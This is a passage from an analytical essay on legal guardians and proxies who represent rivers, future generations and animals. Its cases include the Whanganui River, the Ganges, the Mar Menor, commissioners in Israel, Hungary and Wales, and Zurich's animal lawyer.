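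Morris and Peng, who draw on such cases to argue for training AI on ecological feedback, treat the dredging as evidence that the river's legal status changes how officials reach decisions. They may well be right. Horizons Regional Council's *Further information* describes the Act as the focal point of the project and credits a hapū group, Te Mata Pūau, with a part in management decisions. But a council can require silt curtains on any river, and Ellis's account of the emergency approval gives Te Pou Tupua no role. The checks came from the council and Te Mata Pūau, which both had a stake in the port as partners in its redevelopment. The river could have used a guardian with no other interest in the outcome, which is what the office of Te Pou Tupua is meant to provide.

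Scholars disagree about the framework as a whole. Morris and Peng present it as a model of durable representation because the guardians have a clear mandate in statute. Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, argues that it gives Māori a place in the process while the state keeps the power to decide. In Simon's view, the river becomes a legal subject only through state-approved human proxies, and real change would mean returning authority over land and water to Māori. The limits on the guardians' consent support Simon's point about power. Neither Morris and Peng nor Simon measures whether the river is cleaner or has more fish than it would have had without the Act, which would be the most important evidence of how faithfully the guardians represent it.

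### Officials as guardians of the Ganges

On 20 March 2017, the day the Whanganui Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. The case began as a complaint about illegal building on public land beside a canal. The judges relied partly on a long-standing rule of Indian law that a Hindu idol can be a legal person, with human managers who look after its property.

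They named three officials to act as the rivers' legal parents: the director of the national programme for cleaning the Ganges, the chief secretary of Uttarakhand, who heads the state's civil service, and its advocate general, who represents the state in court. Morris and Peng point out that these officials came from the same administration that had failed to control the pollution for decades. Stone had objected to the Department of the Interior as a guardian because it had many goals, but the guardians of the Ganges might even have had to sue themselves. If the river had sued Uttarakhand for letting sewage into the water, the chief secretary would have been in charge of both the plaintiff and much of the defendant, and the advocate general would have had to choose which of his two clients to represent.

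A legal person can also be sued, so the Uttarakhand government asked the Supreme Court whether victims of Ganges floods could now claim damages from the river, and whether state officials would have to pay. It also objected that the rivers also flow through other states, where its officials have no authority. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017, less than four months after the High Court issued it. Morris and Peng cite liability, federal jurisdiction and practicality as the grounds.

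New Zealand's drafters had dealt with liability in advance. Te Pou Tupua's members are not personally liable for acts done in good faith, and the Crown keeps its existing liability for old contamination and for structures already on the riverbed. The Act also gave the guardians money and a written list of duties, after years of negotiation between the Crown and the iwi. The Indian judges had worked out almost none of this, so the stay is weak evidence about whether a better-designed guardianship could work on the Ganges.

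### Spain's Mar Menor

Spain's parliament chose guardians in a third way for the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on the coast of Murcia. Fertiliser from nearby farms had fed blooms of algae, and in 2019 thousands of fish suffocated in the lagoon's shallows. More than 600,000 people signed a petition that led to a 2022 law making the lagoon and its basin a legal person.

The law divides the guardian's work among three bodies. A committee of 13 representatives has three members from the national government, three from the regional government and seven citizens, who at first came from the group behind the petition. Local town councils and groups such as farmers, fishers and environmentalists choose the members of a monitoring commission. Universities and research institutes propose the independent scientists on the third body, which advises the others on the lagoon's condition. This at least separates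 the people who assess the lagoon from those who negotiate over what to do about it.

Anyone may also go to court to defend the lagoon, so a timid or captured committee cannot keep its case out of court. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives everyone a similar right to sue for nature, and Morris and Peng cite a count of at least 12 such cases by 2016, of which nine succeeded. Stone had preferred a single guardian whose defeats in court would bind the river, partly because he feared that one group after another would bring the same case. Open access also means that a badly prepared lawsuit can set a precedent that hurts the lagoon, and no one can dismiss the volunteer who brought it.

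Members of parliament from the right-wing party Vox challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024. The government issued detailed rules for the three bodies in February 2025, more than two years after the law passed. By 2026 the lagoon's guardians had had little time to use its legal status.

### Whether a river has a point of view

All these laws assume that a river or lagoon has interests for someone to represent. Feinberg thought that a being must have some wants or aims of its own before anyone can act on its behalf. That condition includes animals and, with some argument, future people, but excludes mere things such as rivers. If he is right, a river has no wants for its guardian to misjudge, as a proxy for salmon might misjudge what salmon want, and a guardian who prefers a wild river to a reservoir full of birds is expressing a human taste.

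A reply to this objection comes from Māori law and appears in the third of the Act's values, "I am the River and the River is me". For the Whanganui iwi, the people and the river belong to one whole, and the people owe it certain duties, so a guardian is not the outsider the objection assumes, guessing at the wishes of a separate thing. Other members of the iwi can judge whether a guardian has kept those duties, and the Act requires the guardians to report to them. This answers the question of who checks the proxy better than anything in Stone does. It is less persuasive for people outside the tradition, such as the region's farmers, who have to obey the law whether or not they share the belief behind it. It also doesn't settle what the guardians should do when hapū disagree about a port or a dam.

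Other theorists define a river's interests by its ecological health. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson argued in 1991 that an ecosystem has an interest in keeping the organisation that makes it what it is, even though it feels nothing. A guardian could then cite measurements that outsiders could check, such as oxygen levels, water flow and the number of native fish. The philosopher Harley Cahen had already raised the difficulty that an ecosystem's stability may be only a by-product of plants and animals each pursuing their own survival, in which case the ecosystem has no goal for anyone to serve.

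People also have to choose the standard of health against which a river is measured. New Zealand's rivers contain trout, which settlers introduced for sport and which eat native fish. The Fish and Game Council, which manages trout for anglers, has a seat on the Whanganui's strategy group. A river that is excellent for trout may be poor for whitebait, and the guardian cannot tell from oxygen levels which fish to favour.

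People can support guardianship without settling this dispute. Someone who thinks that only creatures with feelings count could support a river's guardian as a practical way to protect its fish and birds. Stone suggested that economists, who cared only about people, could think of a lake's guardian as the guardian of unborn generations. These supporters would judge the guardian by different evidence, though, and they would disagree about a plan that improved the river for people in a century's time but destroyed its fish.

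## Commissioners for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each created a public office to speak for people not yet born. A single expert headed each office, which had at least one power that officials could not ignore. Only the Welsh office still exists in its original form.

### Israel, 2001 to 2006

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Rose recounts in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (2024) that a single member of parliament had made the case for it. A Knesset document later explained that politicians sometimes dealt with the problems that concerned their voters and hoped that the long run would work out, or would at least become another government's problem. The commissioner would warn them about bills that might harm later generations, for instance through pollution,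 genetic engineering or damage to pension funds.

Candidates for commissioner needed a degree in a relevant field and at least five years' work in it, and could not have been active in politics for the previous two years. A public committee examined them and nominated at least two. The Speaker then chose one with the agreement of the Knesset's House Committee. The only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a former judge. He had four employees.

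Shoham could demand information from state agencies, and he received most draft laws. Committees had to invite him whenever they discussed a bill that he thought would affect future generations. The law did not limit how long he could take to prepare his opinion, so in practice he could delay a bill. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, adds that Shoham claimed the right to give an opinion even when the Knesset had a legal deadline to meet. He used the strong bargaining position this gave him.

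One of Shoham's first investigations was into the pension system, a sensible place to start because a parliament can promise generous pensions now and leave the cost to workers who are too young to vote or not yet born. By Rose's count, he initiated 166 bills during his term, of which 93 became law. That is a large number for such a small office, but it does not show how many of those bills would have passed without him.

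Shoham's term ended in 2006, close to a change of government. Public support for the commissioner had grown since 2001, but the Knesset never appointed a successor. Its members objected to the cost of the office and feared that it had too much authority over their work. The Knesset could leave the post empty without having to dismiss Shoham or argue against future generations. New Zealand's law prevents this for the Whanganui River, whose guardians stay in office until someone replaces them.

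### Hungary's green ombudsman and his successor

An ombudsperson is an independent public officer who investigates and criticises government on behalf of a group. Hungary already had three, for civil rights, data protection and national minorities, when its parliament created a fourth for future generations in 2007. The civic organisation Védegylet had proposed the office in a draft law by László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, who was President of the Republic by the time parliament acted.

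Parliament elected the ombudsman for six years. Candidates had to be outstanding scholars of environmental law or have practised it for at least ten years, and they needed experience of environmental proceedings. Sándor Fülöp took office in 2008 with a staff of 34, most of them lawyers.

Fülöp had more legal power than any other proxy for future generations has had. He could tell a company to stop polluting and, if it refused, ask a court to make it stop and repair the damage. He could also suspend official decisions that directly endangered the environment, refer laws to the Constitutional Court, and read companies' confidential documents. According to Krajnyák, he rarely took polluters to court, partly because this would have meant doing the job of the environmental authorities he was supposed to watch.

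Although the Hungarian commissioner's title referred to future generations, the law required him to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment, which living Hungarians also held. This made his work easier to check, because a villager with a polluted well could petition him and complain if he did nothing.

Fülöp's most lasting intervention concerned the constitution. In 2011 a right-wing government with a two-thirds majority replaced the old constitution with the Fundamental Law. Fülöp asked the drafters to include several principles of environmental law and to mention future generations explicitly. They left out most of the principles, but the text obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations.

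The same constitution ended his independence. In January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced three of the four ombudsmen, with one deputy for future generations and another for national minorities. Supporters argued that separate ombudsmen would interpret the law differently and clash. Fülöp replied that environmental protection needed a range of expertise that would suffer inside a hierarchy. He asked the Constitutional Court to review the merger, but the new commissioner inherited the case and did not pursue it, so the court rejected it.

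Parliament elects the deputy for six years by a two-thirds majority. The deputy cannot sue polluters, and has to ask the commissioner to open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the President of the Republic challenged a law that allowed unlimited drilling and use of groundwater wells, and his petition drew on the deputy's arguments. The Constitutional Court also drew on them when it found the law unconstitutional, relying partly on the article about preserving natural resources for future generations. The deputy could not have brought this case alone, but a weak proxy can evidently win when somebody with the power to act takes up its arguments.

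### Wales and the Newport motorway

The Welsh parliament passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, after a national consultation the year before. The Act sets seven long-term goals and requires public bodies, from the Welsh Government to local councils, to work towards them. A commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress. Welsh ministers choose the commissioner mainly for expertise, but they do not direct the office's work. They appointed Sophie Howe for a single seven-year term, and Derek Walker succeeded her.

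The commissioner's strongest power is the review under section 20 of the Act. After examining how a public body works, the commissioner can make recommendations, and the body must publish a response explaining any it has not followed. Howe used this power twice. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) concerns a further review, Project Ynni. The commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening", according to someone close to the office quoted in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), and cannot delay a decision or challenge it in court.

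Howe's best-known success came through persuasion. The Welsh Government planned to spend £1.4 billion on 22.5 kilometres of new motorway around Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. Howe argued that the road was incompatible with the Act, and that better public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families who had no car. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road because of its cost and the environmental damage it would cause.

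Averchenkova and colleagues report that the first minister publicly called the Act instrumental in the decision, though they accept that its effects are hard to separate from those of other causes. Their evidence on Wales comes partly from anonymous interviews with people close to the commissioners, and these interviewees have reason to think well of the office. Howe's argument about families without cars also concerned people alive in 2019, so someone who gave no weight to future generations could have accepted it.

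The decision may not last, because supporters of a relief road can reopen the question until one is built. Plaid Cymru replaced Labour in government after the election of May 2026, and on 6 October ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport, according to *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (Nation.Cymru, 2026). That morning Walker urged them not to "take Wales backwards", as reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026). The new government has ruled out the cancelled route, but Labour, which cancelled it, now wants a relief road. *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026) quotes a report that Labour's leader supports an amended version of the old route.

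### Rose's survey and his index of powers

For his survey of proxies, Rose searched the 84 countries and territories that the American organisation Freedom House rated as free in 2022. He looked for public bodies with regular access to government or parliament whose job was to bring future generations' interests into decisions in every policy area. He found 25, the earliest from 1993, and 16 of them still existed. They fall into three types:

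- **Independent guardians** are experts who hold no other political office, such as the commissioners in Israel and Wales. Four of the nine still existed.
- **Advisory and coordinating bodies** belong to the government or parliament. Finland's Committee for the Future, for example, consists of members of parliament. Four of the six still existed.
- **Stakeholder councils** bring together groups such as employers, unions and environmental organisations. Belgium's council is one example, and its government must give reasons for rejecting its recommendations. Eight of the ten still existed.

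The councils may last longer because many organised interests have seats on them and therefore a reason to keep them. Those seats could also make the councils less faithful proxies, since an employers' association with a seat still answers to its living members.

Rose also built an index of formal powers with a maximum of 21 points. A body earns one point for each of nine tools, which range from publicity work to the right to go to court, and a tenth point if any of them has what Rose calls hard power. A tool has hard power if officials cannot ignore it, because it delays their decision, brings them before a court or obliges them to answer. The body can earn up to five points for access to the stages of policy-making, from setting the agenda to evaluating results, and up to three for access to parliament, government and the courts. Its legal basis earns one point if it is a decree or by-law,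 two if it is an act of parliament and three if it is the constitution.

Rose's later study compares eight independent guardians, four of which governments or parliaments had dismantled. It leaves out an earlier Welsh commissioner, whose post was only ever temporary. The eight scored as follows:

| Guardian | Instruments (10) | Stages (5) | Branches (3) | Legal basis (3) | Total (21) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
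| Hungary, ombudsman | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 19 | Dismantled 2011 |
| Israel, commissioner | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 | Dismantled 2006 |
| Hungary, deputy commissioner | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 13 | Active |
| Wales, commissioner | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | Active |
| Canada, commissioner | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 | Active |
| Malta, guardian | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Active |
| UK, Sustainable Development Commission | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | Dismantled 2011 |
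| France, council | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Dismantled 1995 |

The index is a rough measure, as Rose acknowledges. It gives one point each for publicity work and the right to propose laws, and it ignores budgets and staff because these are hard to compare across countries. Hungary's deputy scores one point more than the Welsh commissioner because the constitution includes the deputy's office. Yet Rose classes the Welsh office as strong and the Hungarian one as weak, because a strong guardian must be based on an act of parliament and have at least one instrument with hard power. Only the Welsh commissioner and the two dismantled offices at the top of the table meet both conditions.

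### Can politicians create strong guardians?

Some philosophers doubt that a democracy could create a strong guardian. Michael Kates argues that the short-sightedness that makes a guardian necessary would also stop politicians from creating one with any real influence. He compares the attempt to pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps, which gives the bootstrap objection its name. Karsten Jensen similarly asks why people today would reform democracy to represent future generations if they do not take enough account of them already.

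One reply is that people can care about the future and still expect to neglect it when an election is near. Ulysses wanted to sail safely past the Sirens, but he had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would change his mind when he heard them. In the Knesset document, the parliament seems to admit a similar weakness. Legislators also hand some decisions to outside bodies because they do not trust themselves to resist short-term temptations.

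Rose tested the objection by looking at the conditions in which the three strong guardians began. If Kates is right, strong guardians should appear only where politicians are under unusually little short-term pressure. Rose chose five signs of low pressure: few parties in government, institutions that change easily, high economic growth, low unemployment, and widespread values such as altruism and concern for the environment. Wales showed four of them, and the fifth was unclear. Hungary and Israel created the strongest guardians, but Hungary showed only one sign and Israel none, although the evidence on values was unclear in both countries.

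This refutes the claim that strong guardians are impossible, but not a more modest version of the objection. Nobody knows how many proposals for strong guardians failed. Israel is also weaker evidence than its score suggests, because Shoham's power to delay bills existed only where the law set no time limit, and the Knesset may not have meant to give it to him. No guardian in Rose's survey had a formal veto over draft laws. Kates could therefore argue that even the strongest ones did not seriously threaten short-sighted politics.

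### Can strong guardians last?

Other scholars have argued that a strong guardian will not last, because it will clash with elected politicians, who will question its legitimacy and abolish it. Rose calls this the inverted bootstrap objection. Israel fits it well, but Hungary is a weaker example than it first appears. The Hungarian government merged three of the four ombudsmen's offices and rewrote the whole constitution, so it might have abolished a much weaker office too.

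Weak guardians have also disappeared. The oceanographer Jacques Cousteau, president of France's council, resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and the government let the council lapse. The British government closed the Sustainable Development Commission during budget cuts shortly after a change of government. Malta's guardians resigned because their budget was too small, but the government responded with more money and staff.

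Rose concludes that guardians with medium powers seem most likely to survive, especially if they are based on an act of parliament and they and the politicians they advise depend somewhat on each other. This is plausible, but eight cases are too few to establish it. Two of the three strong guardians closed, compared with two of the five weak ones. If the four closures had fallen on the eight offices at random, there would have been a 50% chance of at least two strong ones closing. The earlier literature had predicted trouble for very strong guardians but not for very weak ones, so the idea that very weak guardians are also at risk needs testing on new cases.

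All four closures happened close to a change of government, and people whom Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed in spring 2026 saw the coming Welsh election as a possible turning point. Labour, which had led every Welsh government since 1999, then lost power. The commissioner's office was still operating six months later, in November 2026. This is encouraging but only a partial test, because the new government has had little time to come into conflict with the office.

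Newer offices mostly rely on persuasion. The European Union has had a Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness since 2024. The Balearic Islands passed a law in 2023 to create a commission on future generations but had not set it up by mid-2026. In Cameroon, the king of Mbessa created a commission of about 12 members, and four other traditional kingdoms have copied the idea, though their commissions have no regular budget. A Dutch ombudsperson for future generations is self-appointed.

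Averchenkova and colleagues recommend a middle course: governments must consider a guardian's advice at set stages and give public reasons for rejecting it. Some of their interviewees would also let the Welsh commissioner challenge public bodies in court, which was one of the distinctive powers of Hungary's first ombudsman. They also suggest that parliament, rather than the government, should appoint the commissioner. That would be an improvement, since the commissioner has to criticise the Welsh Government, among other bodies. It would not have protected Shoham's office, which Israel's parliament allowed to lapse.

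### Whether anyone can represent people not yet born

People not yet born cannot authorise anyone to act for them, so Rose relies on Rehfeld's theory, in which acceptance by an audience, here the government or parliament, is enough to make someone a representative. On this view, Shoham represented future Israelis until 2006 and stopped because the Knesset left his post empty. The theory fits what happened, but it lets the politicians whom the proxy is supposed to criticise decide whether future people are represented.

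Karnein argues against Rehfeld that acceptance alone is not enough, and Rose's definition of a proxy includes one norm of the kind she wants. A body counts as a proxy only if it gives future people's interests at least as much weight as all the other interests it serves. This excludes a ministry that mentions future generations in its brochures but ignores their interests in practice. A commissioner could still meet the condition and misunderstand those interests.

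The Swedish political theorist Ludvig Beckman doubts that democracy owes unborn people a representative. He argues that democratic rights belong to people who are subject to a government's power. Today's legislators do not rule the people of the next century, who will have their own parliaments and can repeal any law they dislike. An obvious reply is that they cannot repeal an extinction or a warmer climate. A defender of Beckman can answer that these are harms, and that harming people is different from governing them. For example, a factory that poisons a river across a border wrongs the people downstream but does not govern them.

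Beckman's argument is less convincing for constitutions. Hungary's can be changed only by a two-thirds majority, so people born after 2011 may have to live under rules that most of them reject. This applies even to the article that protects natural resources on their behalf. For ordinary laws, Beckman seems right that the case for a commissioner has to rest on justice towards future people and not on their democratic rights.

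In the title of a paper, Jensen asks whether future generations need representation or consideration. If living people consider future generations' interests themselves, nobody has to claim to speak for them. Much of the Welsh Act works this way. Councils have a legal duty to think about the long term, and the commissioner needs no authority from the unborn to remind them of it. The drawback is that councils also judge how much consideration is enough, even when they are under pressure to save money. A commissioner whose job is to object can make mistakes in that judgement more likely to be noticed, without claiming to represent anybody.

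### Unknown preferences

Even a proxy with a perfect mandate would not know what future people will want, beyond a few predictable needs. Averchenkova and colleagues assume that future people will value clean air, food and water, as well as security, self-determination and a fair distribution of costs and benefits. Supporters and opponents of the Newport motorway could both accept that list and still disagree about the road.

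Shoham said he worked to keep the widest range of choices open for later generations, without deciding what their specific interests were. The American legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss likewise includes conserving options among each generation's duties, along with conserving the quality of the environment and access to natural resources. Keeping options open partly answers Karnein's worry that respecting people's freedom means deferring to preferences they do not have yet, because it lets them decide later.

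The approach works best when only one of the choices is irreversible. A parliament that protects a stretch of coast can allow building there later, but one that allows building cannot easily restore the coast. In other cases, both choices open some options and close others. A new railway gives people more places to live and work, but uses land and money they might have wanted for something else. The proxy cannot simply count the options on each side and has to decide which ones matter, which again requires a view about what future people will value.

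The Welsh commissioners have been more willing to say what future people need. Howe's main report, from 2020, set targets for housing, mental health and other subjects under the repeated heading "What Future Generations Need". Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by an invented ten-year-old called Ameerah, writing from 2050. She thanks the people of the 2020s for clean air and for taking difficult decisions, though a real ten-year-old in 2050 might be angry about those decisions. The foreword is harmless and may work well as a way to make readers think about 2050, but it is no evidence of what future people want, because the office that Ameerah praises wrote her words.

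### The non-identity problem

Most large public decisions change who will be born. The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the resulting problem most fully in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a decision that leads a couple to conceive a month later means they have a different child. After a few generations, almost everyone alive may owe their existence to that decision.

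Parfit imagined a community that must choose between conserving and depleting its resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that, though still worth living. The people who live in the poorer period would never have been born if the community had chosen conservation. Since their lives are worth living, depletion has not made them worse off. Most people still think the community did something wrong, but it is hard to identify anyone it has wronged.

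This threatens the usual argument for having a proxy. If a decision affects people only by making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been, the choice between conservation and depletion affects no one in the distant future, and the all-affected principle gives people living then no claim to be heard. A proxy who tried to speak for particular future people would also have to represent conflicting interests, because people who will exist under only one of the two policies have reason to want that policy.

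The most practical reply is still that a proxy can speak for whoever will be alive. An official who writes fire regulations for a new block of flats does the same for its future tenants. Elected politicians are also regarded as representing their districts, even though residents move in and out. On this view, the proxy represents a position that different people might fill rather than a particular set of people, which seems acceptable for a public office.

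Another reply is based on rights. A person born into slavery has a complaint against the slaveholders, even if their parents would never have met without slavery. People who inherit poisoned water could likewise say that someone had violated their right to clean water, even though they owe their existence to the policy that poisoned it. Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right if the only alternative was never to have existed. This objection is serious for minor rights but much less convincing for slavery.

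Parfit thought that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. He argued that if the same number of people will live under either of two policies, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived under the other policy. A commissioner could follow this rule without solving the metaphysical problem. The problem also matters less for the next few decades, since many of the people who will use Newport's roads in 2050 are already alive.

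Parfit's rule does not apply when the two policies lead to populations of different sizes. A proxy for whoever will be alive cannot say whether a larger and poorer population would be better than a smaller and richer one, because the question is how many people the proxy should speak for. The Israeli law listed demography among the commissioner's subjects, so Shoham might have had to give the Knesset an opinion on such a choice.

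## Zurich's animal lawyer and other advocates for animals

Unlike a commissioner for future generations, a proxy for an animal can often show a court the animal and its injuries. From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich paid a lawyer to represent animals in criminal cases. Elsewhere, judges and ministers have chosen advocates for animals, and some advocates have taken on the role without being chosen by anyone else.

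### How Zurich chose its lawyer

In a Swiss criminal trial, the victim of an assault can take part as an injured party, for instance by asking for more witnesses. When the victim is an animal, these rights belong to its owner. Goetschel (2008) pointed out in *99 Tage Tieranwalt* that this is a flaw because owners commit most of the offences.

In the late 1980s campaigners in Zurich launched a popular initiative to let animal protection groups take part in such trials. A milder counter-proposal gave the role to a single lawyer, and 83% of voters accepted it on 2 June 1991, according to *Amtsverständnis und Ziele des neuen "Rechtsanwalts für Tierschutz in Strafsachen"* (2007), published by the Swiss animal law foundation Stiftung für das Tier im Recht. The first lawyer, Bruno Trinkler, had been the canton's chief prosecutor. Markus Raess followed him and served for 14 years. Antoine Goetschel,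 who had helped draft the original initiative and had long run the foundation, took over in November 2007.

Animal protection groups proposed the lawyer, and the cantonal government made the appointment. *Motion (Abschaffung des kantonalen Tieranwaltes)* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2010) explains that the lawyer belonged to no public authority and took no instructions from one. The lawyer received the police reports and expert opinions, could question the accused, and could appeal if the authorities dropped a case or imposed too light a penalty. Some authorities told Goetschel about a case only after they had dropped it, which left him little time to appeal.

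One of Goetschel's early cases concerned a dog in such bad condition that vets had to put it down. The authority had dropped the case on the grounds that the dog's thick, shaggy coat could have kept its keepers from noticing that it was starving. In another case, a prosecutor asked Goetschel to withdraw an appeal, arguing that a conviction would be disproportionate. He refused, which would have been harder for someone who worked under that prosecutor.

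### Caseload and prosecutions

The post was about half-time and paid 70,000 francs a year, according to Ellner's *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (2010). Over its last ten years, Zurich handled 92 to 190 cases a year. In his first three months Goetschel handled 145, including 35 from his predecessor. Dogs were the victims in 90 of the 145, and farm animals in only 21. Most farm animals live out of sight of anyone likely to report their treatment, and the lawyer could act only once a criminal case existed.

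The best year for comparing Zurich with other cantons is 2008, when it had 190 of Switzerland's 712 reported cases, or 1.43 per 10,000 residents against 0.92 nationally (Stiftung für das Tier im Recht, 2009). Authorities dropped 24% of cases in Zurich and 32% nationwide. Goetschel helped the canton's senior prosecutors write sentencing guidelines for cruelty, and said that in most cases the authorities imposed at least the penalty he asked for.

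The lawyer may well have caused some of this difference, but probably not all of it. St Gallen, where specialised prosecutors now handle animal cases, reported 2.99 cases per 10,000 residents, twice Zurich's rate. And 44% of all Swiss cases reported between 1982 and 1994 came from Zurich, although the post did not exist for most of that period. The canton may have been more diligent than others from the start.

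*Schweizer Tierschutzstrafpraxis 2021* (Körner, Konyo and Künzli 2022) reports that Zurich had 312 cases in 2021, after the post had ended. This was 1.99 per 10,000 residents, slightly below the national rate of about 2.2. Zurich's own prosecutions had kept rising, but it lost its lead because other cantons caught up. Körner and her colleagues add that Zurich has few farms and dogs for its population, and that it is still above average in cases per farm or per dog.

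### The angler and the pike

In February 2009 an angler, Patrick Giger, landed a 22-pound pike from Lake Zurich. He and his friends ate it the same day. The prosecutor asked Goetschel to look into it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are public advocates for animal rights needed*. Paterson (2010) reported in *The hoof, the whole hoof...Swiss to vote on legal rights for animals* that the fight had lasted about ten minutes and that Goetschel argued Giger should have cut the line. The judge acquitted Giger in February 2010. Goetschel still hoped the judge would specify in the written judgment how long such a fight may last, The Guardian (2010) reported.

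On 7 March 2010 the Swiss voted on an initiative that would have required every canton to have an animal lawyer, and 70.5% rejected it. The next day three members of Zurich's parliament proposed abolishing the canton's own animal lawyer post. In *Aufhebung des Amts des Tieranwalts* (Zanetti, Egli and Heusser, 2010), they blamed the defeat partly on Goetschel, who they said had frivolously pursued a successful angler and had taken legal action over billy goats' right to their own image.

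They also inferred that opinion in Zurich had turned since 1991, because 63.5% of the canton's voters had now said no. But these voters were deciding whether to impose the model on all 26 cantons, not whether to keep their own lawyer. Zurich, the canton that knew the animal lawyer best, also had the third-highest yes vote in the country, at 36.5%, according to Bundesamt für Statistik's *Volksinitiative «Gegen Tierquälerei und für einen besseren Rechtsschutz der Tiere»*.

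### How the post ended

A new federal code of criminal procedure, due to take effect on 1 January 2011, gave the canton a legal reason to end the post. The code let cantons give rights in a trial to additional public authorities, but not to private lawyers. The federal government had told parliament in Fedlex (2008) that cantons could still appoint a public animal lawyer under the code. Zurich's government read the code more strictly and held that an authority had to be part of the administration or under state supervision, which ruled out a lawyer as independent as Goetschel. An independent office with a state supervisor might have met this requirement, but the government did not propose one.

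On 10 May 2010 the cantonal parliament gave the lawyer's role to the health department alone. Ellner writes that members abolished the post without noticing. The government assumed they had done so knowingly, because they already had the proposals to abolish it. Körner and colleagues attribute the decision to the lost vote. Goetschel left at the end of 2010, almost a year before his term was due to end. He had warned the organisers of the national initiative that they were putting his post at risk.

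A lawyer in the canton's veterinary office took over the work, with 40% of a full-time job set aside for it. She reported to the cantonal vet, who reported to the elected head of the health department. Der Landbote's *Neues Regime unter Beobachtung* (2010) reports that a spokesman for the department did not deny that she lacked the animal lawyer's independence, but expected no harm from it. Zanetti's proposal would have taken away the veterinary office's rights in trials as well. Kantonsrat Zürich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die parlamentarische Initiative von Claudio Zanetti* (2011) records that a majority of the responsible committee opposed this, noting that cantons without such rights reported far fewer decisions.

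The office has remained active. The *Jahresbericht 2025* of the Veterinäramt des Kantons Zürich records 239 new criminal cases and 233 final convictions that year. Convictions over fish (58) outnumbered those over dogs (50), so the loss of independence has not made fish a lower priority. These figures do not show whether the office hesitates to pursue cases that would embarrass the canton, where independence would matter most.

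### Volunteers in Connecticut's courts

In 2016 Connecticut adopted a cheaper model, known as Desmond's Law after a dog whose killer avoided a conviction by completing a programme for first offenders. In cruelty cases involving cats or dogs, a judge may appoint a separate advocate, who can be a volunteer lawyer or a supervised law student. The state's agriculture department keeps a list of candidates. Advocates can read records, talk to vets and police officers, attend hearings and make recommendations. Unlike Zurich's lawyer, they cannot appeal.

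The law requires the advocate to represent "the interests of justice", which may differ from the interests of the dog. For example, if a dog would recover best by going back to the frightened owner who had neglected it, the advocate might still ask for a conviction and a ban on keeping animals, to deter other people.

In an early Connecticut case, in 2017, a law student argued against letting a man charged over the treatment of several pit bulls enter the programme for first offenders. The judge let him in, but barred him from keeping dogs for two years. Zurich's lawyer had rights in every animal protection case, while a dog in Connecticut gets an advocate only if a judge wants one and a volunteer is available. Vink (2019) argues in *The open society and its animals* that the consideration of animals' interests should not depend entirely on human goodwill. The Connecticut law does not meet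 that standard, although it is much better than providing no advocates.

### Britain's Animal Sentience Committee

The British committee works on policies rather than individual animals. European Union law had required governments to consider animals' welfare as sentient beings, meaning beings that can feel. After Brexit, parliament passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 to fill the gap. It covers all vertebrates except humans, as well as octopuses, crabs and their relatives, which ministers added after a review of the scientific evidence.

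The environment secretary appoints the committee's members. They can examine any UK government policy and report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to its possible harm to animals. The secretary must answer each report in parliament within three months. The committee cannot delay a policy or go to court. Its legal question is only how ministers reached their decision, so a minister who has carefully studied the suffering that a trade deal will cause may still sign it.

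Rose's index of powers classes a duty to answer as hard power, so the committee is somewhat stronger than an ordinary advisory body. It can also deal with farming, which involves far more animals than the cases in any criminal court. Its weakness is that ministers choose the members who will judge them.

### The elephant Happy

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, does not need anyone to appoint it. In 2018 it asked a New York court to free Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977, so that she could move to a sanctuary. It relied on habeas corpus, an old procedure that lets anyone ask a judge to review another person's imprisonment. Its evidence included a 2005 experiment in which Happy repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which suggests that she recognised herself.

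In 2020 the trial judge found the case for moving Happy very persuasive but thought that precedent prevented her from ordering it. On 14 June 2022 New York's highest court dismissed the case by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. The majority thought that extending it to elephants would throw the law on pets, farming and medical research into doubt, and that only a legislature should make so large a change. It added that the organisation was asking for Happy to be moved to a different place of confinement, not freed.

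Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. Wilson pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus for enslaved people, wives and children at times when the law denied them most other rights. He thought the court should have asked whether Happy's confinement was unjust, whatever her general legal status. The majority's fear of disruption is understandable, but the court could have ruled on one elephant, for whom there was strong evidence of self-awareness, without deciding anything about cattle.

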